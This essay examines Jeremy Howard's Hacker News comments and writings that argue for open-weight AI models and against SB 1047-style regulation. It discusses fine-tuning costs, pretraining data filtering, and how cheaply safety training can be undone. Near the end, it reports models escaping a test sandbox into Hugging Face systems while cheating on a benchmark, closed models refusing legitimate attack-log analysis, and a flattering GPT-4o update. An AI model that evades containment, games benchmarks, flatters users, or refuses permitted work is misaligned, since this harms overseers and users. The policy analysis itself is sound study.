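# Jeremy Howard's Hacker News comments on open AI models and AI regulation

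## Who Jeremy Howard is and what the jph00 account posts

Jeremy Howard is an Australian data scientist, entrepreneur and teacher. He co-founded the research group fast.ai and runs Answer.AI, a research and development start-up. He posts on the discussion site Hacker News as jph00, mostly about programming and sometimes about who should be able to use the most powerful AI models. Howard wants developers to be free to give such models away, and he has opposed laws that would stop them, including California's bill SB 1047.

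A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that, run with the model's code, determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify (Howard usually says "open source"). A base model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been adapted to a task such as chat. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

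### fast.ai, ULMFiT and Answer.AI

Howard took a philosophy degree while working as a management consultant, started the email company Fastmail and an insurance-pricing firm, and was later president of Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions. In 2016 he and the mathematician Rachel Thomas founded fast.ai to teach people without a doctorate deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In *The End of Finetuning*, a 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Howard recalled thinking that it would be a waste, and "kind of dangerous", if only a handful of computer science PhDs could use such an important technology. The 2022 course *Practical Deep Learning* fits that account, with nine lessons of about 90 minutes each and no need for special hardware.

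Transfer learning made this affordable. A student takes a model that somebody else has trained to recognise edges, corners and text in images, and fine-tunes it for a new purpose. In a 2026 interview, transcribed in Solveit's *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding*, Howard explained that the expensive training needs to be done only once, and everyone else can then adapt the result cheaply. That works only if whoever trained the model shares the weights, so Howard had a practical stake in their release before it became a political issue for him.

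The same idea, moved from images to text, became ULMFiT, short for Universal Language Model Fine-tuning. Howard had wondered since his student days whether a machine that took in enough text could pass for intelligent. To finish sentences from Wikipedia well, he reasoned, a model would have to pick up a good deal about the world, and fine-tuning could then draw that knowledge out. The method had three stages:

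1. Train a language model to predict the next word of Wikipedia. Howard remembers this taking about eight hours on one gaming graphics card.
2. Continue the same training on text from the target field, in this case film reviews, for about an hour.
3. Fine-tune the result for a few minutes to label each review as positive or negative.

Much of the skill was in fine-tuning the model without destroying what it had already learned. Different layers of a network do different jobs, so Howard gave them different learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment. He also trained the last layer first, then the last two, then the last three. According to the Solveit transcript, adjusting only the last two layers got close to the best published results.

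In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Howard and Ruder reported that their method beat the previous best results on six classification tasks and cut errors by 18 to 24 percent on most of the datasets. With 100 labelled examples, it matched training from scratch on 100 times as much data. They published their trained models and code with the paper.

jph00 has commented on how much of modern AI descends from this work. In October 2025, Hacker News users discussed *A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025), which traces the academic ideas behind the technology. jph00 called it "quite a good overview" but objected that it left out the first two large language models. jph00 added that Alec Radford, who built OpenAI's first GPT model, had named three inspirations, and that ULMFiT was the only one of them that fine-tuned the whole language model for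 later tasks.

ULMFiT did influence Radford. His 2018 announcement, which a host read out on the 2023 podcast, credits it by name. The claim that Radford had assumed the approach would fail until he read the paper rests on Howard's memory of a conversation with a reporter. Howard himself points out that Andrew Dai and Quoc Le fine-tuned a language model in 2015, but says they missed the key insight, which was to start from a large general corpus. Whether ULMFiT came first depends on how much weight one gives that step. I would give it a lot, since chatbots are still trained first on broad text, but that is a judgement.

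Another user, Al-Khwarizmi, argued that researchers had built language models to produce better text and had not expected them to state facts, translate or answer questions. Howard replied that he had created ULMFiT because he thought this approach would lead to generally capable language systems: "It wasn't an accident." The 2018 abstract partly supports him, since it presents the method as applicable to any language task. But the paper tested only classification, and each task needed its own fine-tuning. Al-Khwarizmi was talking about models that do new tasks on request, and Howard agreed that this ability came later, with GPT-2.

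Answer.AI has continued this work. Its first project, in March 2024, was free software for training a model with 70 billion weights on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that "training" here meant fine-tuning an existing model, not necessarily building one from scratch. He explained that storing the weights at reduced precision cuts the memory they need to 35 gigabytes. That is still too much for one 24-gigabyte card, so the software splits the model across two.

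### Hacker News and the June 2026 feed

Hacker News belongs to Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Users submit links, comment on them, and reply to one another. According to the site's *FAQ*, the basic ranking rule divides an item's points by a power of its age, so new items displace old ones quickly. Comments are ranked the same way. Users can upvote comments, and those with enough karma (roughly, upvotes received minus downvotes) can also downvote them, except for direct replies to themselves. The site fades the text of downvoted comments. High karma does not raise a user's posts in the ranking. Threads close after two weeks.

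People write Hacker News comments quickly, for that day's readers, and usually in reply to one person. The account's feed of 10 June 2026 (jph00, 2026) shows Howard's comments without the remarks he was answering, which can make him sound more abrupt than he did in the original threads.

The feed contains 20 comments, dated 12 February to 4 June 2026. Four concern access to powerful AI. Two of these were posted on 28 February in the thread "We Will Not Be Divided", and the other two on 7 and 9 April in "System Card: Claude Mythos Preview". The other 16 cover various topics. Howard explains a consonant in the romanisation of Chinese, complains that Hacker News still garbles Japanese web addresses, and defends the small database SQLite for serious use. In a thread about Maine's plan to ban large data centres (9 April), he objects to the phrase "already substantially completed" because the builders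 had spent $450 million of an eventual $1.65 billion.

These twenty recent comments span less than four months, so they can't reliably show how much of the account's full history each topic takes up. Howard's interest in access to models predates them. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote about OpenAI's refusal to publish a trained model, which he called unusual in a field that normally shared them.

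About fifteen of the 20 comments contradict or correct somebody. Most are a few sentences long, and the tone can be sharp. On 29 May, in "SQLite is all you need for durable workflows", jph00 told another user that they seemed to have "a rather limited understanding" of concurrency. On 11 May, in "I returned to AWS and was reminded why I left", he wrote that people who defend Amazon's cloud service almost always lack experience of running large systems without it. He also discloses his interests. On 12 February, in "Polis: Open-source platform for large-scale civic deliberation", he mentioned that he sits on the board of the organisation that runs the platform.

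### The comments on technical practice

The most mathematical exchange concerns a percentage. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, warned against having AI generate large amounts of code that nobody intends to read. She cited a study by the research group METR, which found that developers using early-2025 AI tools thought they were working 20 percent faster when they were in fact 19 percent slower. Thomas called that "nearly a 40% difference". In the Hacker News thread on the essay, a reader took the figure for a blunder and asked how to trust the author. Howard, whom Thomas thanks for comments on her drafts, answered on 14 February with a log-ratio. Set normal speed at 1, so that the developers felt they were working at 1.2 and were really working at 0.81:

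$$\ln\frac{1.2}{0.81} = \ln 1.2 - \ln 0.81 \approx 0.182 + 0.211 = 0.393$$

This measure is appealing because it is symmetric, so swapping the two speeds changes the sign of the answer but not its size. An ordinary percentage depends on which number you start from. For example, 1.2 is 48 percent more than 0.81, but 0.81 is about 33 percent less than 1.2.

The reply, which appears in a saved copy of jph00's threads, applied the method to an extreme case in which developers felt 99 percent faster but were 99 percent slower. The same calculation then gives ln(1.99/0.01), or about 5.29, but nobody can be 529 percent slower. The objector also thought it more likely that the author had done bad maths than that she had used logarithms. Another user answered that she has a mathematics doctorate from Duke, but that doesn't establish whether the calculation is correct.

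Howard's arithmetic is right, and the measure is standard. The objector is also right, because a log-ratio is close to a percentage change only when the change is small. Thomas doesn't show the calculation, and adding 20 and 19 gives 39 percentage points, which most readers would have understood immediately.

In *Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine*, an interview that Machine Learning Street Talk published on 3 March 2026, Howard compared AI coding to playing a slot machine. The programmer adjusts the prompt, pulls the lever, sometimes wins, and feels more in control than they are. Howard said a model now types perhaps 90 percent of his code but hasn't made him much more productive, "because that was never the slow bit". The slow part is software engineering, which means deciding what the pieces of a program should be and how they fit together. He saw no evidence that language models were getting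 better at it.

One of his own examples doesn't fit well with the claim that AI models are bad at engineering. A new version of IPyKernel, the program of more than 5,000 lines that runs Python notebooks, kept crashing Answer.AI's software, and Howard could not work out why. Over two tiring weeks, AI models produced a version that, as far as he could tell, was the only one that worked correctly. But no person understood the code, so he did not know whether to build a product on it. A complaint that people can't understand the models' code is narrower than the general claim, and it will probably stay true for longer.

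His remedy is literate programming, an older way of working in which code and its explanation share one document. On 8 March 2026, in a comment on the link "We should revisit literate programming in the agent era", Howard wrote that he had done nearly all his coding this way for about a decade. He built nbdev, a tool for this that keeps code, documentation and tests together in notebooks. Answer.AI then combined it with language models to make Solveit, which he said the whole company uses, "even our lawyers, HR, etc".

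A leading objection in that thread was that prose is ambiguous and goes out of date without anyone noticing, because no computer executes it. Tests inside the notebook help with the code but don't catch outdated prose. More damaging criticism came from Husain (2026), a former maintainer of nbdev. In *Why I Stopped Using nbdev*, he reported that AI coding tools confuse the notebook with the code nbdev generates from it, because they learned from conventional source files. He also named five other prominent maintainers and users who had made similar moves. Husain wants the setting in which AI is most likely to succeed, while Howard wants one in which the person comes out understanding more. Howard argues, mainly from his own company's experience, that a shared, live Python session helps the AI as well.

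He argues from experience again in "If you're an LLM, please read this" (18 February 2026), which concerns llms.txt, a plain-text file that points AI programs to the useful parts of a website. The page for one of his lectures, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Jeremy Howard (Fast.ai)* (2019), now opens with such a pointer. Howard wrote that the files are for an individual user's AI agent and have nothing to do with the crawlers that gather pages for big AI companies. He said his own agents read them every day. A site owner replied that Howard's website describes the files as being for "LLMs such as Claude", and that Claude had never touched the ones on his servers. Both reports can be true, because Howard's experience shows that the files work for someone who sets up his software to look for them, but not how many people do so.

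On 2 December 2025, jph00 joined a discussion of how companies train models to behave. The user the-needful had submitted "Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document", about a text describing the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. A user had extracted the text from the model, and an Anthropic employee had confirmed it was real. One commenter dismissed the method as using AI to fix AI, and added that "Sam", apparently OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had said this does not work well. jph00 replied that Sam was wrong if he had said so, that he is not an AI researcher, and that Anthropic had used "this kind of approach from the start". He linked to the company's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

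Howard was correct that Anthropic had been training with written principles for years, but there was a difference, which his "kind of" allows for. Another commenter noticed that Claude had somehow memorised the new document and suspected that Anthropic was using something other than the known techniques.

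## The claim that a model cannot be made safe before it is used

Howard's case for open models rests on the technical claim that nobody can guarantee a model is safe until somebody has built it into a working system. He set out the reasoning for legislators in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), while California was considering SB 1047. His argument depends on two definitions. Release means making a model's weights and code available to someone else, for free or for money. Deployment means creating and running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A company can deploy a model for years without releasing it, and a system that runs only inside the company still counts as a deployment. Howard wants the law to regulate deployment but not release.

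### From a list of numbers to a working system

Howard's argument starts with what a developer releases. The weights are a list of numbers. Howard prints the first ten from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and they begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004. The code that uses them has fewer than 300 lines. It turns each word of the input into another list of numbers, multiplies those by the weights, adds up the results, makes a small change such as replacing negative numbers with zeros, and repeats. The output is also a list of numbers. During training, software compares that output with a target, usually the next word of a real sentence, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target.

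A model's output doesn't affect anything outside the computer until somebody connects it to something, such as a chat window or a program that decides who gets a welfare payment. Howard cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services, as an example of the damage a connected algorithm can do.

So far the argument proves little, because a computer virus is also just a list of numbers, and publishing one can still do harm. Howard acknowledges this, saying twice that people can still use weights to do harm. The important part of his argument is about fine-tuning.

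Usually more than 99 percent of the computation goes into training the base model, so whoever receives the weights can change how the model behaves with relatively little computation. A developer who tests a model before release tests only one version of it, and other people will alter that version. Howard thinks a deployed system is different because its operator can see how it behaves in practice, check what goes in and out, and give a person the power to overrule it.

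Two days later, in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) called the lack of any guarantee "a basic mathematical necessity" and doubted that anyone in the technical AI community disagreed. But he gives no proof, and his claim depends partly on how cheaply people can fine-tune a model to do something dangerous, which varies between models and can be measured.

### Qwen, Dolphin and two gaming cards

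Howard's main example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model. When Leonard Lin, who studied its censorship, asked about Taiwan, the model answered that Taiwan "has never been a country". When Lin asked in Chinese about detention camps in Xinjiang, it called them a complete lie. Other developers fine-tuned the model to make a version called Dolphin, using about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Dolphin described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and said China had detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. It also wrongly named the Kuomintang as Taiwan's governing party in 2024. Howard points out that a Western audience will welcome this change and the Chinese Communist Party probably won't, though the technique is the same either way.

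Howard describes Dolphin inconsistently, which weakens the example. He first calls it a fine-tune of the censored model, but later in the same essay he writes that its makers started from the Qwen 2 base model. If the later description is right, they never had to remove the political training, because they adapted the base model separately from its Chinese developer. Llama 2-Chat 70B is better evidence. Meta had trained it to refuse harmful requests, and Lermen and colleagues undid that training for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

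Answer.AI's software for fine-tuning on two gaming graphics cards shows why Howard thinks ordinary people can make such changes. The team's announcement, *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024), explains that compressing each weight to four bits leaves only 16 possible values, too few for the small adjustments that training makes. The software therefore leaves the compressed weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, usually less than 1 percent of the model's size. A suitable desktop computer cost under $10,000 at the time, and renting one cost about $0.60 an hour. The team wanted people to make their own personalised models "so that they are in control of their own AI systems".

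The software was not initially suited to all "ordinary people". The team called it an alpha release and advised anyone uncomfortable with debugging models to wait a few months. The method has since become easier to use, and Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* now covers it as part of the company's standard tools.

### The comparison with pen and paper

Howard concludes that a model is a general-purpose tool, like pen and paper, the printing press or the computer, and that it makes no sense to call such a tool safe or unsafe. Nobody can ensure that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. Authorities have tried to control such tools at the source. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission to publish books, and in the early 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given it access to encrypted communications. Howard prefers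 laws against particular uses, such as those against libel, false advertising and computer hacking.

Howard writes that pen and paper can help someone design a cancer drug or a weapon of mass destruction, and that an AI model can too. The comparison is fair as a point about guaranteeing safety, but tools differ in how much they contribute. Pen and paper supply none of the chemistry needed, and a capable model might supply a lot of it.

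Howard's list also includes only technologies that, in his view, turned out well. It leaves out enriched uranium and dangerous pathogens, which have good uses but which governments control at the source. He could reply that neither is a general-purpose tool. The question is then whether a model has to be general in this sense, or whether a developer can make one that is good at most things but bad at building weapons.

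### Safeguards inside the weights

Howard writes that a developer can install safeguards in a system, but "there is no equivalent capability for a model". This was close to true in June 2024, when developers mostly taught a finished model to refuse certain requests or tried to make it unlearn a subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (each a small adjustment of the weights), and often far fewer, could consistently undo such methods. The model still contained the knowledge, so an attacker only had to recover it.

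O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping the knowledge out of the models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they used a keyword filter to flag documents containing at least two terms from a list they compiled from papers on dual-use biology. In the strictest version, they threw out everything the filter flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the documents flagged in the final phase and put back the ones it classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

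The researchers tested the models on biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. They lost nothing measurable on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing biology, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. So developers can put a safeguard into the weights themselves, and Howard was wrong to rule it out.

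That safeguard is far from a guarantee, however. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of undoing it. O'Brien and colleagues had run four attacks in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so one attack takes a little under 10 processor-hours, or about $50 for an attacker who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, but they expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make.

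Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

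Better filtering may help too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective for very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

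Another approach is to confine a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects to parts that can be removed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models in which separate modules learned virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer could delete those modules before a release and keep the full model for trusted users. Howard would presumably dislike that arrangement, since he objects to a few companies having better models than everyone else. The method's test was also much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens of hostile fine-tuning per subject. It may be impossible to separate a dangerous subject from a useful one if they overlap heavily.

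None of this helps much if the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstracts of biology papers along with questions about them, and the models answered well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles the way a model processes harmful material, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. (Then again, someone who has found the right paper can read it without the model.)

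Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. Qwen's answers about Taiwan mostly reflect attitudes, so Howard's example comes from the area where his claim is strongest.

Some prominent safety researchers now accept much of what Howard says about guarantees. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble for most people. They also want developers to attack their own models before release and measure how dangerous the results are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same recommendation.

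Howard's argument doesn't account for this kind of test. A developer can't know what every recipient will do with a model, but can learn a good deal about what it would enable them to do. The test can miss things, since someone may later think of a better attack. It is also rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such results before release.

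### Agents, and releases that nobody can recall

In 2024 Howard described base models as predictors of missing words. That description fits less well when developers train models to act as agents that browse the web, run programs and send messages. Howard partly answers this by counting it as deployment when a developer connects a model to outside systems during training, so a law on deployment would cover it. An agent that uses the live internet during training would therefore count as deployed, even if no customer has used it.

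An agent trained only in a sealed simulation is a harder case. By Howard's definitions it could still be just a model, and its developer could release it without deploying it. Yet its skill at using tools would be in the weights, and the recipient might need only a short program to use it. The more of this training the developer does, the less work remains at the point where Howard wants the law to apply. Filtering is also less effective for an agent with web search, which can look up what its developer left out.

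The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports Howard's focus on systems. It attributes risk both to models themselves and to how they interact with people, institutions and other technology. This is a reason to regulate deployment, but it doesn't show that release should be exempt from regulation.

Howard acknowledges that rules on deployment would not stop a bad actor who means to cause harm, though they would stop well-meaning people from causing it by accident. He thinks society has to choose between tighter control, with direct access only for employees of big technology companies, and wider access for good and bad people alike.

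A mistake in that choice is hard to correct, because nobody can recall released weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not remove the existing copies. A developer who holds a model back can still release it later, so uncertainty about what a model can do is a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, so that problems appear while the developer can still fix them.

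Howard acknowledges that anyone can copy released weights, but doesn't treat this as a reason for caution. He argues that outsiders need full access to study models properly and build defences, so waiting would also do harm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also opposed restrictions in 2024 because it found that the evidence did not yet justify them, but it wanted the government to improve its ability to monitor models and act as they improved. By August 2026 the *Singapore Consensus* included a warning that some models might enable serious misuse if their developers released the weights, even with safeguards.

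Nobody can use Howard's technical claim to locate that point, because it applies equally to the weakest and most powerful models. He ends the June 2024 essay by asking how likely it is that an open-source superintelligent AI would save humanity from extinction.

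## The argument that restricting AI concentrates power

Howard's political argument is that rules meant to make powerful AI safe would leave it in the hands of a few companies and governments, and that this would be more dangerous than sharing it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the fullest version. "Dislightenment" is his word for undoing the Enlightenment, in which a frightened society gives up on openness and trusts a powerful few to protect it. The essay is dated 10 July 2023. Its web address contains 2023-11-07, but the text describes open models as of July, so the printed date is almost certainly right.

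### FAR, and how the essay began

The essay began as a red-team review (a deliberate search for weaknesses) of *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (FAR), a white paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. Howard points out that many of them had ties to OpenAI or Google. FAR gives three reasons for regulating the most capable general-purpose models: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a model in use can fail, and a model can spread quickly once somebody steals, copies or publishes it. FAR argues that rules for particular industries would help but would miss some of the worst risks.

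They proposed safety standards, enforced either by a regulator with the power to punish or by licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models. They also thought it might be prudent not to open-source dangerous capabilities until developers could show how to deploy them safely. The scheme would not have covered smaller and weaker models.

Howard had been thinking about the subject for years. He discussed it with more than 70 experts, and Yo Shavit, who co-wrote FAR, helped him strengthen the criticism. His 2019 post on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 quoted *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors that recommended consulting widely and learning from computer security. By 2023 the report's lead author was OpenAI's head of policy, and Howard thought the company had given up that humility in favor of control. In May 2023, Howard,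 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority, and argued that the people who control a technology have usually been a greater danger than the technology itself.

### The argument, step by step

Howard considers two futures. In one, progress levels off, and FAR's rules would at worst be unnecessary and help established firms. In the other, AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. His argument is about the second:

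1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, for the reasons in the previous section. A law that demands a guarantee therefore makes developers keep the weights to themselves and offer only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
2. People inside those companies keep the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows.
3. If AI becomes extremely powerful, nobody without the full model can compete with those who have it. Howard thinks such a gap is unsustainable.
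4. Outsiders with money train their own models, at perhaps $100 million each in 2023. Those with fewer scruples get one through theft, bribery or blackmail.
5. To stop them, governments would have to watch every computer that could help with training, including gaming machines whose owners could pool them over the internet.
6. Power collects among the few with full access and the officials who grant it. A licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.
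7. Such differences in power end in violence or in the subjection of everyone else. A struggle over AI might even trigger the catastrophe that regulators wanted to prevent.

Howard thinks the law should instead regulate how models are used, making whoever does harm with a model liable for it. He would require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and would require an audit before the riskiest connections. He also wants governments to harden the infrastructure itself. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he argues, securing all those printers would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers. He also wants society to support open models so that many kinds of experts can look for threats and counter them.

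Steps 4 and 6 are in tension. If people can copy weights easily, nobody can hoard them for long. Howard's list of future "haves" includes big companies, governments, organised crime, users of darknet sites and anyone with a friend who has a copy, which is a large and varied group. The people left out would be those who obey the law. That is a serious objection to licensing, but it doesn't show that a small elite would rule everyone else.

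Step 5 depends on how much hardware training requires. Shavit had written that policing people's own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and Howard replies that control would not work without it. So far, though, the leading models have come from companies with very large data centres, which a government could inspect without policing home computers. The problem would arise later, if better methods reduced the hardware needed. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, alarmed by talk of modifying laptop chips, would accept controls only on machines too powerful to run at home, and only if ordinary computers would not pass the limit as technology improved. But a fixed limit would eventually cover home computers, and raising it to exempt them might eventually permit dangerous training.

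Howard also unfairly calls one passage in FAR a non sequitur. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. But in that passage FAR calls for testing before deployment, the stage he wants to regulate.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Howard posted his first two comments of 2026 on this subject on 28 February, in a thread about an open letter from Google and OpenAI employees. The employees supported Anthropic, which had refused to let the US government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March.

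In the first comment, jph00 restated step 3, arguing that if only government and big tech have access to powerful AI, "asymmetry is guaranteed" and the world becomes more dangerous and unstable. In the saved copy of jph00's threads, someone replied that, ideally, nobody would create sufficiently powerful AI until the necessary safety mechanisms existed. Howard leaves out this option because he compares only closed and open access to a powerful AI that already exists. His essay implies that nobody could enforce such a delay, which takes the argument back to step 5.

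In the second comment, Howard wrote that people have always used this kind of thinking to excuse hoarding new sources of power, and that Enlightenment thinking largely won out in the West, to society's benefit. The essay's examples are education and the vote. But every voter gets one vote, while a downloaded model is far more useful to someone with a data centre than to someone with a laptop. The essay itself warns of a feudal society in which an elite owns the computing power, and releasing model weights doesn't change who owns it.

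The letter is an awkward setting for Howard's argument, because controlling its models allowed Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon. The Pentagon could have downloaded an open-weight model and removed any safeguards without asking anyone. But the refusal depended on a few executives who might change their minds, and Howard objects to that sort of dependence.

### The Mythos Preview thread

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far. The company offered the model only to selected organisations and did not plan to make it generally available. According to Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public altogether. He thought the reason was much better this time, since anyone with a credit card could otherwise have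 used Mythos to find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

In the Hacker News thread *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview*, the user NinjaTrance complained that Anthropic was studying weapons and misaligned models while ignoring political risks, such as dictators using AI to run an oppressive bureaucracy. Howard, apparently agreeing, wrote that this had "always been the glaring blind spot" of most of the AI safety community, and that their proposals mostly made such risks worse. Another user answered that it made sense to worry about everyone dying before existing oppression getting worse.

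On 9 April Howard, posting as jph00, replied that this person was "deeply misunderstanding the issue". He wrote that restricting AI creates a "rivalrous good", which some people can have only at the expense of others. He argued that powerful groups then fight over it and use violence to keep it, which results in global feudalism. Howard claimed that this makes human extinction far more likely. Even if everybody survived, he added, about 99 percent of human welfare would be lost, compared with 100 percent in an extinction.

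The second claim is easier to examine with a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of extinction under some policy and *q* the chance of lasting feudalism. On Howard's figures, the expected loss is

$$L = p + 0.99\,q$$

Suppose restricting AI lowers the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. It still does more harm than good if it raises the chance of feudalism by more than about 5.05 points. If feudalism would destroy only half of human welfare, the break-even point is 10. So a lot depends on the 99 percent, which Howard doesn't justify. Extinction is also permanent, whereas people have overthrown feudal rulers before. (The essay suggests that with AI surveillance they might not manage it again.)

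His first claim, that hoarding makes extinction more likely, would matter more if it were true. States could plausibly fight over a decisive technology, but sharing the weights might not stop them, since a government could be just as afraid of a rival with more chips.

### A rule for the leading lab

In June 2026 Howard extended his worry that a lab's lead could keep growing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In a passage Willison quoted on 10 June, he proposed barring the lab with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research, while letting all the others use it. He wrote that the frontier would then stand still "by definition" and that the rule would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for its own research and saying it would sabotage others who tried.

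Howard added that he did not want to slow self-improvement at all and would rather "open it up and democratize it". The proposal was a challenge to labs that say they favour slowing down.

The rule would not do what he says, because the second-placed lab could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The former leader could then use the new model to move ahead again. A leader could also keep working with its second-best model, or leave its best one unranked. The rule might well keep the labs close together, which seems to be what Howard cares about most. People who do want to slow down may not like that, because a lab in a close race finds it hard to pause.

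### Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Howard expects most people to use powerful models "to create, and to protect", and he bases this partly on computer security, where outsiders can inspect open software and report its flaws. The best evidence for his view is an incident in July 2026. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself.

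Mozilla's experience is harder for Howard to use. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla could do this without a general release, so a developer can give defenders a head start by choosing who gets a model first. But a small charity or a volunteer who maintains an obscure program is less likely to be chosen, and less likely to have time to fix what a model finds.

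The security specialist Joshua Saxe objected when the US government restricted the model in June. He writes in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that all the evidence so far points to defenders gaining more than attackers. He also says that hired testers nearly always broke into the companies he worked for, and that every organisation has a huge number of unrepaired weaknesses. These facts explain why defenders need help, but they also suggest that an attacker with a new tool would find plenty to attack before the repairs were finished.

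The case for openness looks weaker in biology. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source but warns that attack may far outpace defence in the long run, because engineers can strengthen infrastructure while human bodies stay roughly as vulnerable as they are. Howard's essay proposes securing DNA printers, which could help. He argues that defenders will find the weak points because "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it", but this shows only that a capable AI could find them. Someone would still have to secure every printer before an attacker found an unsecured one.

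Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) takes a calmer view of misuse. Its author expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments to then panic and ban them. Most attacks with biological weapons have killed nobody, and a model that made them twice as effective would probably cause alarm before there was one that made them a thousand times as effective. The author concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

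### If the danger is loss of control

More defenders may not help if the model itself is the attacker. Howard spends little time on this possibility. He notes FAR's concern about deceptive models, calls the robot apocalypse "a striking and engaging idea", and recommends staying calm. His main reply is that safety research needs access to the best models, which he says was OpenAI's and Anthropic's reason for building them. Open weights let outsiders study how a model works and test ways of controlling it, but they also let anybody run the model with those controls removed.

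Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also worries that nobody can recall released weights. According to Axios, he argues that this makes increasingly capable open models harder to control. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle whether he is right, since OpenAI's models were closed and that did not prevent it. The incident contradicts Howard's 2023 claim that developing a model can't be harmful, unless connecting a model to a test environment counts as use, which it probably would under his 2024 definition of deployment.

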